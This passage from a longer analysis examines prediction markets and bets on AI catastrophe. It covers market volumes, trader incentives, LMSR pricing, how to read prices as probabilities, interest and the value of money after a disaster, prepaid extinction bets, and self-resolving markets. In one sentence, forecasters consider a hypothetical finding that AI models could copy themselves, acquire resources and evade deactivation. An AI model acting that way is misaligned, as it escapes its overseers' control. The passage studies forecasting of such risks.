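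People trade far more on which company will have the best AI model at the end of each month. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) puts Polymarket's volume on that question at $4.2 million for October 2026, and its monthly figures add up to about $200 million over 15 months. Monthly volume has dropped sharply since December 2025, when it reached $36.3 million. Kalshi's version, which asks about named models instead of companies, drew only $96,867 in October.

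Even a single losing contract can attract more traders than a question on AI risk. In January 2026, 439 people traded on whether xAI would have the best model, according to Struct's *Will xAI have the top AI model at the end of January*, more than twice as many as had traded on the question about criminal charges by June. These markets are tiny compared with sports markets. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi's volume on the football World Cup had reached $24.2 billion by 14 July.

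Metaculus has no trading, so its figures reflect opinions rather than bets. By October 2025, 76 people had answered its question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), and the site showed a 2% chance. Manifold's traders gave extinction a 5% chance before 2030, a deadline 70 years earlier. A forum post, *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, argues that Manifold's extinction markets trade "more like opinion polls", because those who bet on extinction could never collect, while those who bet against it can earn more on other questions.

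More trade might not make these prices more accurate. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), whose author runs the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, examined 5,703 settled markets on Kalshi and Polymarket. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more volume were more accurate. Shorter markets showed no significant relationship. This is mildly encouraging because most questions on AI risk run for longer than 90 days, but the result is only a correlation, and the heavily traded questions may be the ones that get more news coverage.

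### Paying people to take part

Forecasting on SciCast spiked after it made small payments for activity, but the spikes don't show whether accuracy improved. Laskey and colleagues were still testing incentives for accuracy when they described the spikes in January 2015.

Payment per trade is easy to exploit. With an LMSR, an expert can buy ten contracts and sell them back at no cost, provided nobody trades in between. If the sponsor paid $1 per trade, she could earn $2 each time without making a forecast. A fixed monthly fee for reviewing every question avoids this because she earns the same whether or not she trades, but the organiser can't easily tell whether she reviewed the questions carefully or just clicked through the pages.

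Trades that people make only to earn a fee can also distort the price. Suppose someone moves the price of A from 0.10 to 0.15 just to earn the fee. With *b* at 100, an expert who thinks the probability is 10% expects to gain only 1.1 by correcting the price, so in a group of ten the error may last for weeks.

SciCast rewarded accuracy with prizes. Over four months from November 2014, it offered $2,250 to spend at Amazon to each of the top 15 participants and $225 to each of the next 135, for a total of about $64,000. Because 15th place paid ten times as much as 16th, participants near the boundary had a reason to take risks.

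With ten experts and one prize, this incentive can be strong. Suppose the prize goes to the best log score on A and all ten experts believe 20%. If everyone reports 20%, each gets a tenth of the prize. If one of them reports 30%, she wins the whole prize if A happens, so her expected share doubles to a fifth. Paying each expert in proportion to their score doesn't create this incentive.

A sponsor can also pay people to post offers. *Proposal: Liquid Prediction Markets for AI Forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Polymarket rewards traders who keep competitive offers open. Polymarket spent an average of $17,000 a day on these rewards, but only $5 a day in the market on whether AI would win gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The post attributes the thin order books on Polymarket's roughly 25 AI questions to low rewards, and proposes that outsiders fund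 higher rewards.

Traders earn these rewards for keeping offers open, regardless of what they know, and the rewards don't remove adverse selection. Suppose a trader earns the full $5 a day for offering to sell 1,000 contracts on A at $0.15. A serious incident raises the probability of A to 60%, and someone buys all 1,000 before she can withdraw the offer. She loses $450 on average, or 90 days' rewards.

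### Endowments, play money and sessions

A sponsor can give each expert a starting endowment so that they can trade without risking their own savings. If each of the ten receives 50 contracts on A and 50 on "not A", the gift costs 500 units in total whatever happens. An expert who never trades still receives 50 units, so the endowment rewards joining rather than forecasting, but it also gives everyone something to sell from the first day.

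An uneven endowment creates a reason to trade. Suppose five experts each get 100 contracts on A and the other five each get 100 on "not A". The total cost is still 500, but an expert who doesn't trade will end up with either 100 units or nothing. Those who dislike risk will want to swap some of their contracts, as students did in the Caltech experiments. The no-trade theorem assumes nobody has such a motive, so it no longer applies. These swaps carry no information about A, but they give informed experts someone to trade with. At a price of 0.10, one group's contracts are worth 10 per person and the other's 90, so the organiser would have to assign them by lot or make up the difference in cash.

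Play money removes traders' financial risk. It rewards people who enjoy forecasting or want a high place in the rankings, and it costs the sponsor almost nothing. But a trader can use it to make a public point about AI without losing real money, and someone with valuable private information gains little by revealing it. Play money works best when people care about their record over many questions, but a panel that trades on three questions about 2028 and 2030 would wait years for its first results.

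In scheduled sessions, the organiser rewards people for being present at the same time. Paying for the hour rather than for each trade gives them no reason to trade just to be paid. But the people who can attend may not be those who know most. A busy engineer, for example, might be willing to give ten minutes a week but not an hour.

### Traders who link separate markets

Sometimes the people who know different parts of an answer can't trade in the same market. For example, two AI companies might each run an internal market on C and bar outsiders to protect confidential information. *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zhou, 2025) tested whether intermediaries with no information of their own can connect such markets.

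In each three-minute round of the experiment, one of three equally likely states was true. Traders in the left market knew one state that was false, and traders in the right market knew the other false state. Neither group could see or use the other's market. The intermediaries were given no clue but could trade in both. Each market had a contract on each state, which paid 20 points if that state was true. If prices reflected both clues, the true state's contract would cost 20 points and the others nothing. If traders relied only on their own clue, the true state's contract would cost 10.

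The 216 students traded in groups of 10 or 14. Each group had eight informed traders, four in each of two markets, and either two or six intermediaries. Most groups played 12 rounds after some training.

With six intermediaries, prices were closer to the full-information level than to the separate-clues level from the first half of the experiment. In groups of ten, prices were no closer to the full-information level in the first six rounds, but clearly closer in the last six. The share of informed traders in those groups who could name the true state after trading rose from 74% to 84%. If they had guessed from their own clue alone, they would have been right half the time.

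Besides profiting from price differences between the markets, the intermediaries traded on what they could infer from the two prices together. Suppose both of Ruth and Daniel's obstacles to an automated researcher are gone, but Ruth and Daniel trade in separate markets. Each market prices C at 0.45, so there is no price difference to exploit. An intermediary who sees that both prices have risen from 0.275 can still infer that both obstacles are gone and buy C in both markets until its price reaches 0.80. Similarly, the students who acted as intermediaries mostly bought the true state's contract from informed traders in both markets, whereas simple arbitrage would have meant buying in one and selling in the other.

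With only two intermediaries, there was little competition to push prices to the right level. In the later rounds, those two earned about 5 points more than the informed traders, who averaged 319. Choo and colleagues think the informed traders gradually learned to read offers that nobody had accepted, but their evidence is indirect. With six intermediaries, the extra profit disappeared.

The later rounds are encouraging for a group of ten, and they also suggest that experts should practise on questions that resolve quickly. But the students knew exactly how to combine the two clues, while an intermediary trading on AI risk would have to guess how to combine a test result at one company with a chip order at another. Her trades could also leak one company's confidential results to the other.

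Intermediaries between public markets must also check that the contracts match. In October 2026, Polymarket's market on the best model settled in Google's favor, while Kalshi's three listed contracts, each on a specific model, all settled No because none of those models came first. Someone who had bet on a Google model on Kalshi and against Google on Polymarket would have lost both bets. DeFi Rate also notes that the two venues check the leaderboard two hours apart and break ties differently.

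### AI agents as traders

AI agents can make trades that are too small to be worth an expert's time. With *b* at 100, the expected gain of 0.21 from correcting A from 0.10 to 0.12 could cover an agent's running cost of 20 cents. An agent can also watch thirty questions day and night, act as an intermediary, and withdraw old offers when news arrives. All of this helps only if the agent's forecasts are better than the current price.

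Early results came from play-money trading. *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, described a Manifold contest between humans and bots with a prize of 250,000 mana. All the bots it showed were making small profits, including one that used FutureSearch's forecasts. According to Asterisk, FutureSearch's system, which used GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, outperformed most human traders. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting, so it has an interest in that claim, and newer models have long since replaced the two it used.

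Asterisk also cites an October 2025 claim by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI systems might surpass the best human forecasters in late 2026. Any such comparison has to use questions that have already resolved. It can show whether an agent forecasts elections or product releases well, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the agent would forecast a $10 billion disaster of a kind that has never happened.

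Even accurate agents may add little information if they share a model and read the same news. Suppose that every agent's errors have the same variance, σ², and that *r* is the correlation between any two agents' errors. If *n* agents' estimates are averaged, the variance of the error is

σ² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

With a correlation of 0.8, ten agents are equivalent to only 1.2 independent ones, and adding more agents can never raise that figure above 1.25. With a correlation of 0.2, ten agents are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones. An organiser would therefore gain more from a few agents with different models and sources than from hundreds of copies of the best one.

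Similar agents are also poor counterparties for each other, because they mostly want the same side of a bet. They can, however, move a market maker's price a long way. Suppose five copies of an agent misread the same report and conclude that A has a 65% chance. With *b* at 100, they can push the price from 0.10 to 0.65 while each risks less than 20 units. To an observer, it looks as if five traders have independently reached the same view. Sceptics would have to risk 187 units to undo the move.

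A limit on each account does not prevent this, since an operator can open more accounts. The organiser could instead give all agents built on the same model one shared budget, and publish how much of the latest price change came from them. She could also assign different sources to different agents, such as legislation to one and safety tests to another. But agents with only public documents cannot supply the unpublished result that Ruth knows, and giving it to them would raise the same confidentiality problem as letting her trade.

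## Reading a probability from the price

On 16 October 2004, a contract on the Iowa Electronic Markets that would pay $1 if John Kerry won the US presidential election cost $0.39. Hahn and Tetlock took this to mean that the market "believed" he had a 39% chance. The price comes from traders with different opinions, and it also depends on their wealth, their caution and whether they may have better uses for their money. These other factors mostly don't matter for an election less than three weeks away, but for a disaster that might happen in 2030, they can affect the price as much as the traders' opinions do.

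### Whose belief the price shows

In an LMSR, risk-neutral traders with enough money each move the price to their own probability. The price therefore reflects only the last trader's view and never settles, as Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022) note in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*. With the ten experts, the price of A is 0.65 after the most alarmed one trades, and falls to 0.02 if the most sceptical one trades an hour later.

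More cautious traders stop before the price reaches their own probability. A common way to model caution is logarithmic utility, under which doubling a trader's wealth always adds the same satisfaction, however rich she is. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, show that at a price of π, such a trader with wealth *y* and belief *q* buys

*y* × (*q* − π) ÷ (π × (1 − π))

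contracts, or sells if the number is negative. If these traders deal only with each other, purchases and sales balance when the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. With equal wealth, the ten experts would set a price of 0.19, which is their mean. If the expert at 65% had five times as much money as each of the others, the price would be 0.32.

This result depends on traders' attitude to risk. *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Prediction Market Accuracy* (He and Treich, 2012) proves that when traders have equal wealth, only logarithmic utility makes the price equal their mean belief for every possible set of beliefs. Other kinds of caution guarantee this only if beliefs are spread symmetrically around 50%, but most forecasts of AI catastrophe are near zero and a few are high. Some kinds of caution also allow more than one price. In one of the paper's examples, two traders who put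 the probability at 10% and 90%, and who become more cautious as they get richer, could trade at 0.24, 0.50 or 0.76.

Logarithmic utility also implies very large bets. At a price of 0.19, the expert who thinks A has a 2% chance would stake 89% of her money on "not A". She might do that with a small trading budget, but probably not with her savings.

### Manski's objection and the reply

The economist Charles Manski questioned whether prices should be read as probabilities. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2006) considers risk-neutral traders who disagree. A trader with a fixed budget stakes all of it whenever the price differs, even slightly, from her own estimate of the probability.

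At a price of 0.25, a unit of money buys four contracts on A but 1.33 on "not A". The two sides buy the same number of contracts only if the people betting against A put in three times as much money as those betting on it. If the ten experts have equal budgets, the price settles at 0.25. Those at 40% and 65% put everything on A, and the seven below 25% put everything on "not A". The expert at 25%, who is indifferent, stakes a third of her budget on A, which makes the two sides equal. If the most alarmed expert changed his forecast from 65% to 99%, the price would stay the same.

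Groups with very different beliefs can therefore produce the same price. In this model, a price of π is consistent with any mean belief between π² and 2π − π². At a price of 0.10, the mean could be as low as 1%, if nine traders in ten are sure A will not happen and the tenth gives it a chance of just over 10%. It could also be as high as 19%, if nine give A a chance of just under 10% and the tenth is certain it will happen.

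Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that this is a worst case, because real people rarely bet everything on a slight advantage. They simulated traders with several degrees of caution and beliefs spread evenly over 10 percentage points. The price was typically within one percentage point of the traders' mean belief.

They also compared prices with stated beliefs. On the eve of the 2004 election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost $0.55, and 62% of poll respondents thought he was more likely to win. Under every combination of assumptions they tried, these figures implied that people gave him, on average, a 54% to 59% chance of winning. A larger test used a free contest in which an average of 1,320 players gave probabilities for each American football game over four seasons. Market prices were close to the players' mean and median forecasts. Where the two differed, prices were further from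 50%, as theory predicts if traders are more cautious than logarithmic utility implies.

These tests are less reassuring for A than for football because the ten experts' beliefs span 63 points, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices are less dependable near 0 and 1 or when beliefs are widely spread. The table applies four models to the same ten beliefs. The last model assumes exponential utility, which means that a trader's appetite for risk does not depend on her wealth. The amount she trades is proportional to the difference between her log-odds and the market's, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

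| How the ten experts trade | Price of A |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, ample money, LMSR | 0.02 to 0.65, depending on who trades last |
| Risk-neutral, equal fixed budgets | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic utility, equal wealth | 0.19 |
| Exponential utility, equal caution | 0.13 |

Even without the first row, differences in how people bet are enough to move the price between 0.13 and 0.25. An organiser who wants the mean belief should ask each expert for a probability.

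When Manski's paper first circulated, Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called it a red herring. The post argued that supporters of markets claim only that prices predict well, and that Manski had not shown that any other method predicts better. The mean belief is indeed the wrong target when people hold complementary evidence, like Ruth and Daniel, whose separate estimates of 45% became 80% once they combined their evidence. But this defence depends on a record of past predictions, which exists for elections and football games but not for $10 billion AI incidents, so users of those prices have to ask what determines them.

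### Repeated trading with a market maker

Yu and colleagues model cautious traders who keep returning to an automated market maker. They assume that each trader's belief stays fixed and that she makes whatever trade looks best at the time, without planning ahead. If everyone trades often enough, the price converges. At that point, no trader can become better off, judged by her own belief, without making another trader worse off or leaving the market maker below its starting utility.

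In an LMSR market on a yes/no question, if traders have exponential utility, the final log-odds are exactly a weighted average of the traders' log-odds and those of the starting price. The starting price has a weight of *b*. Each trader's weight is her risk tolerance, which is the number of contracts she wants per unit of difference between her log-odds and the market's.

Suppose each of the ten experts has a risk tolerance of 20, so that together they have a weight of 200.

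| *b* | Final price from a start at 0.10 | Final price from a start at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.118 | 0.217 |
| 1,000 | 0.104 | 0.421 |

With *b* at 1,000, the sponsor's opening guess has five times the weight of all ten experts combined. If she has no opinion, she might start the market at 0.50 and then take the resulting price of 42% as the view of a group whose median is 11%. She can easily correct for this if she knows how cautious the traders are, but she usually won't know that.

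The formula also holds only if everyone keeps trading. In *Probabilistic Beliefs in Forecasting and Prediction Markets*, Hassoun (2026) examined 5.2 million trades on Polymarket and found that in about three-quarters of cases, an account that traded in a market did so only once. If each expert trades once with *b* at 100, each moves the market's log-odds a sixth of the way to her own. Starting from 0.10, the price ends at 0.20 if they trade from least to most alarmed, and at 0.08 in the reverse order.

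For some other kinds of caution, the order in which people trade affects the final price even when trading continues indefinitely. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, with two traders and three possible outcomes, the final price of one outcome is 0.346 or 0.378 depending on who trades first. They prove that this effect disappears as the number of traders grows, but that gives little assurance for a group of ten.

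### Inferring beliefs from a sparse order book

The visible orders in an order book might show how widely beliefs differ, but they are a biased sample because they leave out people whose views are close to the market price. Someone who believes the probability is 12% has little reason to post an offer when the price is 0.13.

Hassoun tries to correct for this. He assumes that beliefs follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and that the closer a belief is to the midpoint between the best offers, the less likely it is to appear as an order. He then uses a computer to search for the curve that, after this filtering, best fits the visible orders, giving larger orders more weight.

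He applied the method to 100 snapshots of Polymarket's order book during a basketball game between the New York Knicks and the Boston Celtics in May 2025. Early on, the visible orders implied a mean belief of about 82% that Boston would win. In the last minute, after New York had come from behind to lead by a point, the mean was about 24%. When the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, the estimates of belief were more spread out.

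This shows that the method follows the course of a game, but the score does too. Hassoun claims no formal measure of fit, and nobody asked the traders what they believed. He also treats the midpoint as the average of their hidden beliefs, which Manski disputes. The fitting procedure allows only curves with a single peak, so it cannot detect a group split into two camps, as experts on AI risk may well be.

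Orders on A would also distort the method's estimates because experts build a safety margin into their prices. In the earlier order book, the expert who offered to sell at 0.18 put the probability at 10%, and the expert who bid 0.08 put it at 12%. Reading those prices as beliefs would wrongly rank the seller's probability above the bidder's. The book also had only four orders from which to estimate the model's three free parameters. For a panel of ten, a short questionnaire would take less effort and be much more informative.

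Another chapter of the thesis finds that Polymarket is most accurate when its prices respond moderately to traders' beliefs. But that chapter treats Polymarket mainly as an automated market maker, while the chapter on basketball treats it as an order book. This unresolved conflict makes the finding hard to interpret.

### Stakes locked up for years

Suppose a version of A ran for ten years, the organiser paid no interest on stakes, and traders could safely earn 4% a year elsewhere. A payment of 1 unit in ten years is then worth 1/1.04<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.68, today. Someone certain that A will not happen pays at most 0.68 for "not A", which is the same as selling A at 0.32. The price of A can therefore stay near 0.32 even if every trader thinks A is impossible.

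People with less extreme views also have reason not to trade. An expert who gives A a 10% probability values a contract on A at 0.07 and one on "not A" at 0.61, so she buys A only below 0.07 and sells it only above 0.39. If all ten experts held that view, an LMSR price that started between 0.07 and 0.39 would not move. The sponsor might take the unchanged price as agreement with her starting price.

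For two people to trade with each other, their beliefs must differ enough to make up for the interest both of them lose.

| Years until payment | Most that anyone pays for "not A" | Lowest price at which anyone sells A | Smallest difference in beliefs that allows a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 4 points |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 22 points |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 48 points |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.54 | No trade possible |

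Contract A itself could take about five years to pay. In the ten-year version, the expert who gives a probability of 65% would be the only possible buyer, and only the six experts who give 12% or less would sell to him. They would trade at a price between 0.34 and 0.44, although the group's mean probability is 19%. If the contract took more than about 18 years to pay, even someone certain that A will happen and someone certain that it won't could not agree on a price.

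Lost interest also makes prices move without any news about AI. The lowest selling price falls from 0.32 to 0.18 as the time left shrinks from ten years to five, and an observer could mistake the decline for growing optimism. If interest rates rose from 4% to 5%, the ten-year price would rise to 0.39. Traders can avoid some of the lost interest by selling early, but someone who pays 0.68 for "not A" must sell at 0.70 a year later just to match the interest, and she can't count on finding a buyer at that price in a market of ten traders.

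Letting the stakes earn interest corrects this. If the organiser invests them at 4% and adds the proceeds to the payment, a winning contract pays 1.48 after ten years. That is worth 1 unit today, so a risk-neutral trader who gives A a 10% chance again breaks even at a price of 0.10. Paying each trader interest on her own stake has the same effect. A slightly lower rate still removes most of the distortion. At 3%, someone certain that A will not happen would sell at any price above 0.09.

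An expert with credit card debt at 20% does better by paying it off than by earning the safe rate on money held in the market. A sponsor could instead give each expert an endowment that they cannot withdraw until the market resolves. Experts would then give up no outside income by betting it, so lost interest would no longer affect the price.

The sponsor also forgoes interest on her reserve. An LMSR with *b* at 100 and a starting price of 0.10 requires a reserve of 230.3 units. If that money earns nothing for five years instead of 4% a year, she gives up about 50 units, or about eleven times the 4.44 units she would expect to lose to traders who correctly moved the price to 0.20.

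### What money is worth after a disaster

Even with full interest, a contract on A pays out in a world where A has happened, and money may be worth more or less to the winner there. Let *m* be the value of an extra unit of money if A happens, compared with its value if A does not. A buyer who believes *p* and pays π breaks even when

*p* × *m* × (1 − π) = (1 − *p*) × π,

which gives a price of

π = *pm* ÷ (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

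The table shows what this does to a belief of 10%, and what a price of 0.10 would mean if everyone had the same *m*.

| Value of money if A happens (*m*) | Break-even price for a belief of 10% | Belief behind a price of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.053 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 3.6% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 1.1% |

Money might lose most of its value if a disaster destroyed banks or left little to buy. For human extinction, *m* is zero, and so is the break-even price for anyone who isn't certain of extinction. Someone who gives extinction a 90% chance would pay no more for the contract than someone who gives it 1%. If stakes also earn nothing for ten years, nobody sells below 0.32, so a displayed price between 0 and 0.32 reflects something other than ordinary self-interest. Bets that pay the pessimist in advance avoid the problem of a worthless payout, because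 she can spend the money before any extinction.

For smaller disasters, money is often worth more afterwards. An engineer with half her wealth in AI company shares might lose that half if A happened. Under logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the wealth, so her *m* is 2. She might buy contracts on A at 0.15 even if she thinks A has only a 10% chance of happening, just as people insure their houses at a price above the expected loss. Anyone who reads the price as a probability will then overestimate how likely traders think A is, because part of the price is an insurance premium.

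He and Treich work out the effect on a whole market. If each of the ten experts has logarithmic utility and 100 units, and would lose 50 if A happened, the price is 0.32 instead of 0.19. If each would instead gain 50, perhaps because a disaster would bring work to safety consultants, the price is 0.14. These effects cancel out if gains and losses average zero and are unrelated to people's beliefs. A panel recruited largely from AI companies would probably not meet that condition, since most of its members would lose from the same event.

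The distortion is probably small for A. A loss of $10 billion is tiny compared with the world economy, so *m* should be close to 1 for anyone without a direct stake in the companies involved. The distortion becomes serious when an organiser lists contracts for several levels of severity. Suppose everyone believes the figures in the second column.

| Outcome | Probability | Value of money | Price |
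|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 89% | 1 | 0.864 |
| $10 billion to $1 trillion of harm | 8% | 1 | 0.078 |
| More than $1 trillion, but not extinction | 2% | 3 | 0.058 |
| Extinction | 1% | 0 | 0 |

The prices make the trillion-dollar disaster look almost three times as likely as the traders believe, and extinction look impossible, even though they add up to 1 like a proper forecast. An organiser could ask traders how much they would gain or lose in each case and adjust the prices accordingly, but the answers would be as uncertain as guesses about the judges' error rates.

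### Share prices and interest rates

Ordinary financial assets avoid some of these problems. Shares can pay dividends and bonds pay interest, so someone who thinks one is too cheap can buy it and collect the payments even if nobody else ever agrees with her. This helps anchor the price. A contract on A pays nothing until it resolves, and apart from any interest or subsidy, whatever one trader gains another loses. Bond markets also have far more traders and money than any panel, which is a reason to look there for what investors expect from AI.

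In their 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used real interest rates (rates after inflation) to infer what markets expected from AI. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect available information. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer, because extra money will be worth less to them later, or if they expect it to kill everyone. In both cases, lenders would demand a higher rate and borrowers would be willing to pay it. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so they concluded that markets did not expect such an AI within about 30 years, or else were badly mistaken.

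The argument has an advantage over a contract on extinction, because a pessimist can borrow and spend now, so she benefits before the disaster and does not have to collect afterwards. The argument also uses prices set by investors with large sums at stake.

Interest rates are an imprecise measure of moderate risks. Suppose there is a probability *P* that within 30 years money will be worthless to lenders, because of either extinction or enormous wealth, and that nothing else changes. A 30-year loan then keeps 1 − *P* of its value. To compensate, the annual rate must rise by (1/(1 − *P*))<sup>1/30</sup> − 1. That is 2.3 percentage points if *P* is 50%, but only 0.35 points if *P* is 10%. A rise of 2.3 points would be hard to miss, but changes in government borrowing, population ageing or central bank policy could easily hide a rise of 0.35 points.

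Some expectations about AI could lower interest rates. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, as may investors who expect the gains to go to a few companies. A high real rate wouldn't show whether investors expected prosperity or extinction, because either expectation would raise it. Low rates are reasonable evidence that most investors don't confidently expect an AI transformation soon. But a sponsor can't use them to tell whether A has a 2% or a 20% chance, because even a certain loss of $10 billion would be too small to affect the world's saving.

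## Paying forecasters when the outcome is distant or cannot be observed

Contract A pays by the end of 2031. A sponsor may also want to know the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, but nobody could collect on a Yes, and a No would pay too late for most of the ten experts. Other questions, such as whether a licensing law prevented a disaster, have no observable answer. An organiser can still pay for forecasts on such questions, but most methods base the payment on somebody's opinion instead of the event. They may therefore reward forecasters for agreeing with each other instead of for being right.

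### Payment in advance

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that humans failed to align with their aims has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface then. Because Caplan paid in advance, Yudkowsky can spend the money even if his prediction turns out to be right.

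Suppose money elsewhere earns 2% a year above inflation, so $100 grows to $129 in 13 years. If *p* is the probability that the world ends, the expected repayment is (1 − *p*) × $200, which equals $129 when *p* is about 35%. By this calculation, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he thinks the end is more likely than that, and Caplan expects to gain if he thinks it less likely.

But the calculation assumes that each man would otherwise spend the $100 now. If Caplan would otherwise save it, his savings would also be worthless after the end of the world. If the world survives, the bet pays him 5.5% a year and his savings pay 2%, so he should prefer the bet however likely he thinks the end of the world is. If Yudkowsky could borrow at 2%, he would owe a bank $129 in 2030 instead of owing Caplan $200, and nothing after the end of the world. He should then refuse the bet, however pessimistic he is. Caplan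 calls the bet primarily one that real interest rates stay below 5.5%. In the comments on the original post by Caplan (2017), the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan.

A prepaid bet therefore reveals a belief only if its implied interest rate is higher than the rate at which the pessimist could borrow elsewhere. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a bet that comes closer to meeting this condition. Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date in 2030. Doubling the money in less than four years is a return of at least 19% a year, and the bet breaks even if the probability that the world ends is about 46%. Caplan argues that pessimists who took their own view seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their final years. But lenders limit loans by income, and someone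 who gives the end of the world a 50% chance still has an even chance of having to repay the debt.

People may also accept such bets for other reasons. Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky wanted to use Caplan's winning streak to keep the world from ending, and he said the bet was not necessarily "a strong epistemic stance".

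The sceptic must also trust the borrower, and a commenter on the 2017 post pointed out that Yudkowsky's credit risk was related to his belief. Someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment. If Caplan thought there was a 10% chance of default even if the world survived, his break-even probability of the world ending would fall from 35% to 28%. At a 35% chance of default, he would break even only if he were certain the world would survive. Collateral could reduce this risk, but a pessimist who locks up $200 in cash to receive $100 gains nothing from being paid early. A house would be better collateral because he could keep living in it.

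Prepaid bets reward accuracy, since the repayment depends on whether the world survives, but they work only between people who disagree enormously. If money earns 2% a year elsewhere, someone who borrows $100 and gives extinction a 3% chance over 13 years would break even by repaying $133, compared with $129 if there were no risk of extinction. That raises the annual interest rate only from 2% to 2.24%, and nobody can judge a private borrower's reliability precisely enough for that difference to matter.

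### A nearer question or a later price

Forecasters can also bet on something observable sooner. In August 2026, William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. His side breaks even if the probability of such growth is 20%, or 33% if money would be worth only half as much to them in such a boom.

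Official statistics can settle that bet, so it rewards accurate forecasts of growth. People could learn about extinction from it only if they agreed on how explosive growth affects the risk. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) suggests how hard this is. In the interview, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a study of 22 people in two groups, one that put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and one that put it at 0.1%. The researchers looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. On average, the participants expected the answer to the best question to close only about one point of the 25-point gap.

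The two groups would have no reason to trade on some nearer questions. For example, they gave almost the same probability, 88% and 90%, that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Other questions matter a great deal but seem unlikely to resolve yes. The sceptics said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation, but they gave that finding only a 1% chance. Without it, they would have to lower their estimate only to 0.09% to be consistent.

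An organiser could instead keep the original question and settle each contract on the market's later price. A contract on extinction by 2100 might pay the market price at the end of 2027. A new contract would then pay the price at the end of 2028, and so on, so traders would be paid every year. If the last contract in the chain pays on the event itself, the first traders have a reason to think about the event, because each price is a forecast of the next one.

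If no contract in the chain ever pays out on the event itself, traders' expectations can sustain any price. Suppose a contract pays next year's price, and every trader privately gives extinction a 3% chance but expects that price to be 0.30. Then 0.30 is a fair price today, and a trader who sells at 0.30 because she believes the chance is 3% gains nothing when the contract pays 0.30.

Occasional checks against the truth would help, at least for questions that an expensive investigation could answer. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the sponsor pays for one and settles the contract on its findings. If traders expect a Yes with a probability of 3%, today's price should be

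0.1 × 0.03 + 0.9 × the price they expect next year.

For traders who want a 10% annual return, a price of 0.30 today makes sense only if they expect 0.33 next year and 0.36 the year after. At that rate the price would have to exceed 1 within 13 years, which is impossible, so traders who think far enough ahead would not pay 0.30. No investigation can settle a question about extinction early.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, found a worse problem with paying people according to later reports. Suppose an LMSR scores each forecaster against the report four steps later. If successive reports alternate between 1% and 99%, each forecaster moves far from the previous report and exactly matches the later one. With *b* at 100, each earns 450 units. Nobody gains by deviating from the pattern, and the sponsor's loss grows with every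 report.

### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring everyone against one final report. Their market works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, replaces the current probability once, and leaves.
2. After each report, the market ends with a fixed probability, such as 10%.
3. When it ends, the last report becomes the reference, *r*.
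4. The last few forecasters, including the one who made the reference report, receive a flat fee.
5. Everyone else is paid for how much they moved the probability towards *r*. Someone who changed it from *p* to *q* receives

*b* × (*r* × ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))).

This is the ordinary LMSR payment, averaged as if the event had a probability of *r*. The same market can run on contracts that each pay *r* instead of 1 or 0. If Ruth moves the probability from 0.10 to 0.20 with *b* at 100, she gains 8.5 if the final report *r* is 0.25 and loses 3.7 if it is 0.10.

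The last forecaster's report is used in place of the outcome because she has seen everyone else's reports and has evidence of her own. If Ruth, an earlier forecaster, thinks the probability is 20% and reports it honestly, she should expect the final report to be 20% on average. She can't predict whether it will be higher or lower, since it would differ from hers only because of evidence she hasn't seen.

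But Ruth might also influence the final report by lying. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the probability starts at 50%. The first forecaster's evidence moves her to either 49% or 99%, and the second forecaster knows almost nothing. Suppose the first forecaster's evidence points to 49%. With *b* at 100, an honest report earns her almost nothing. If she reports 99%, the second forecaster believes her and also reports about 99%, which earns her 64.

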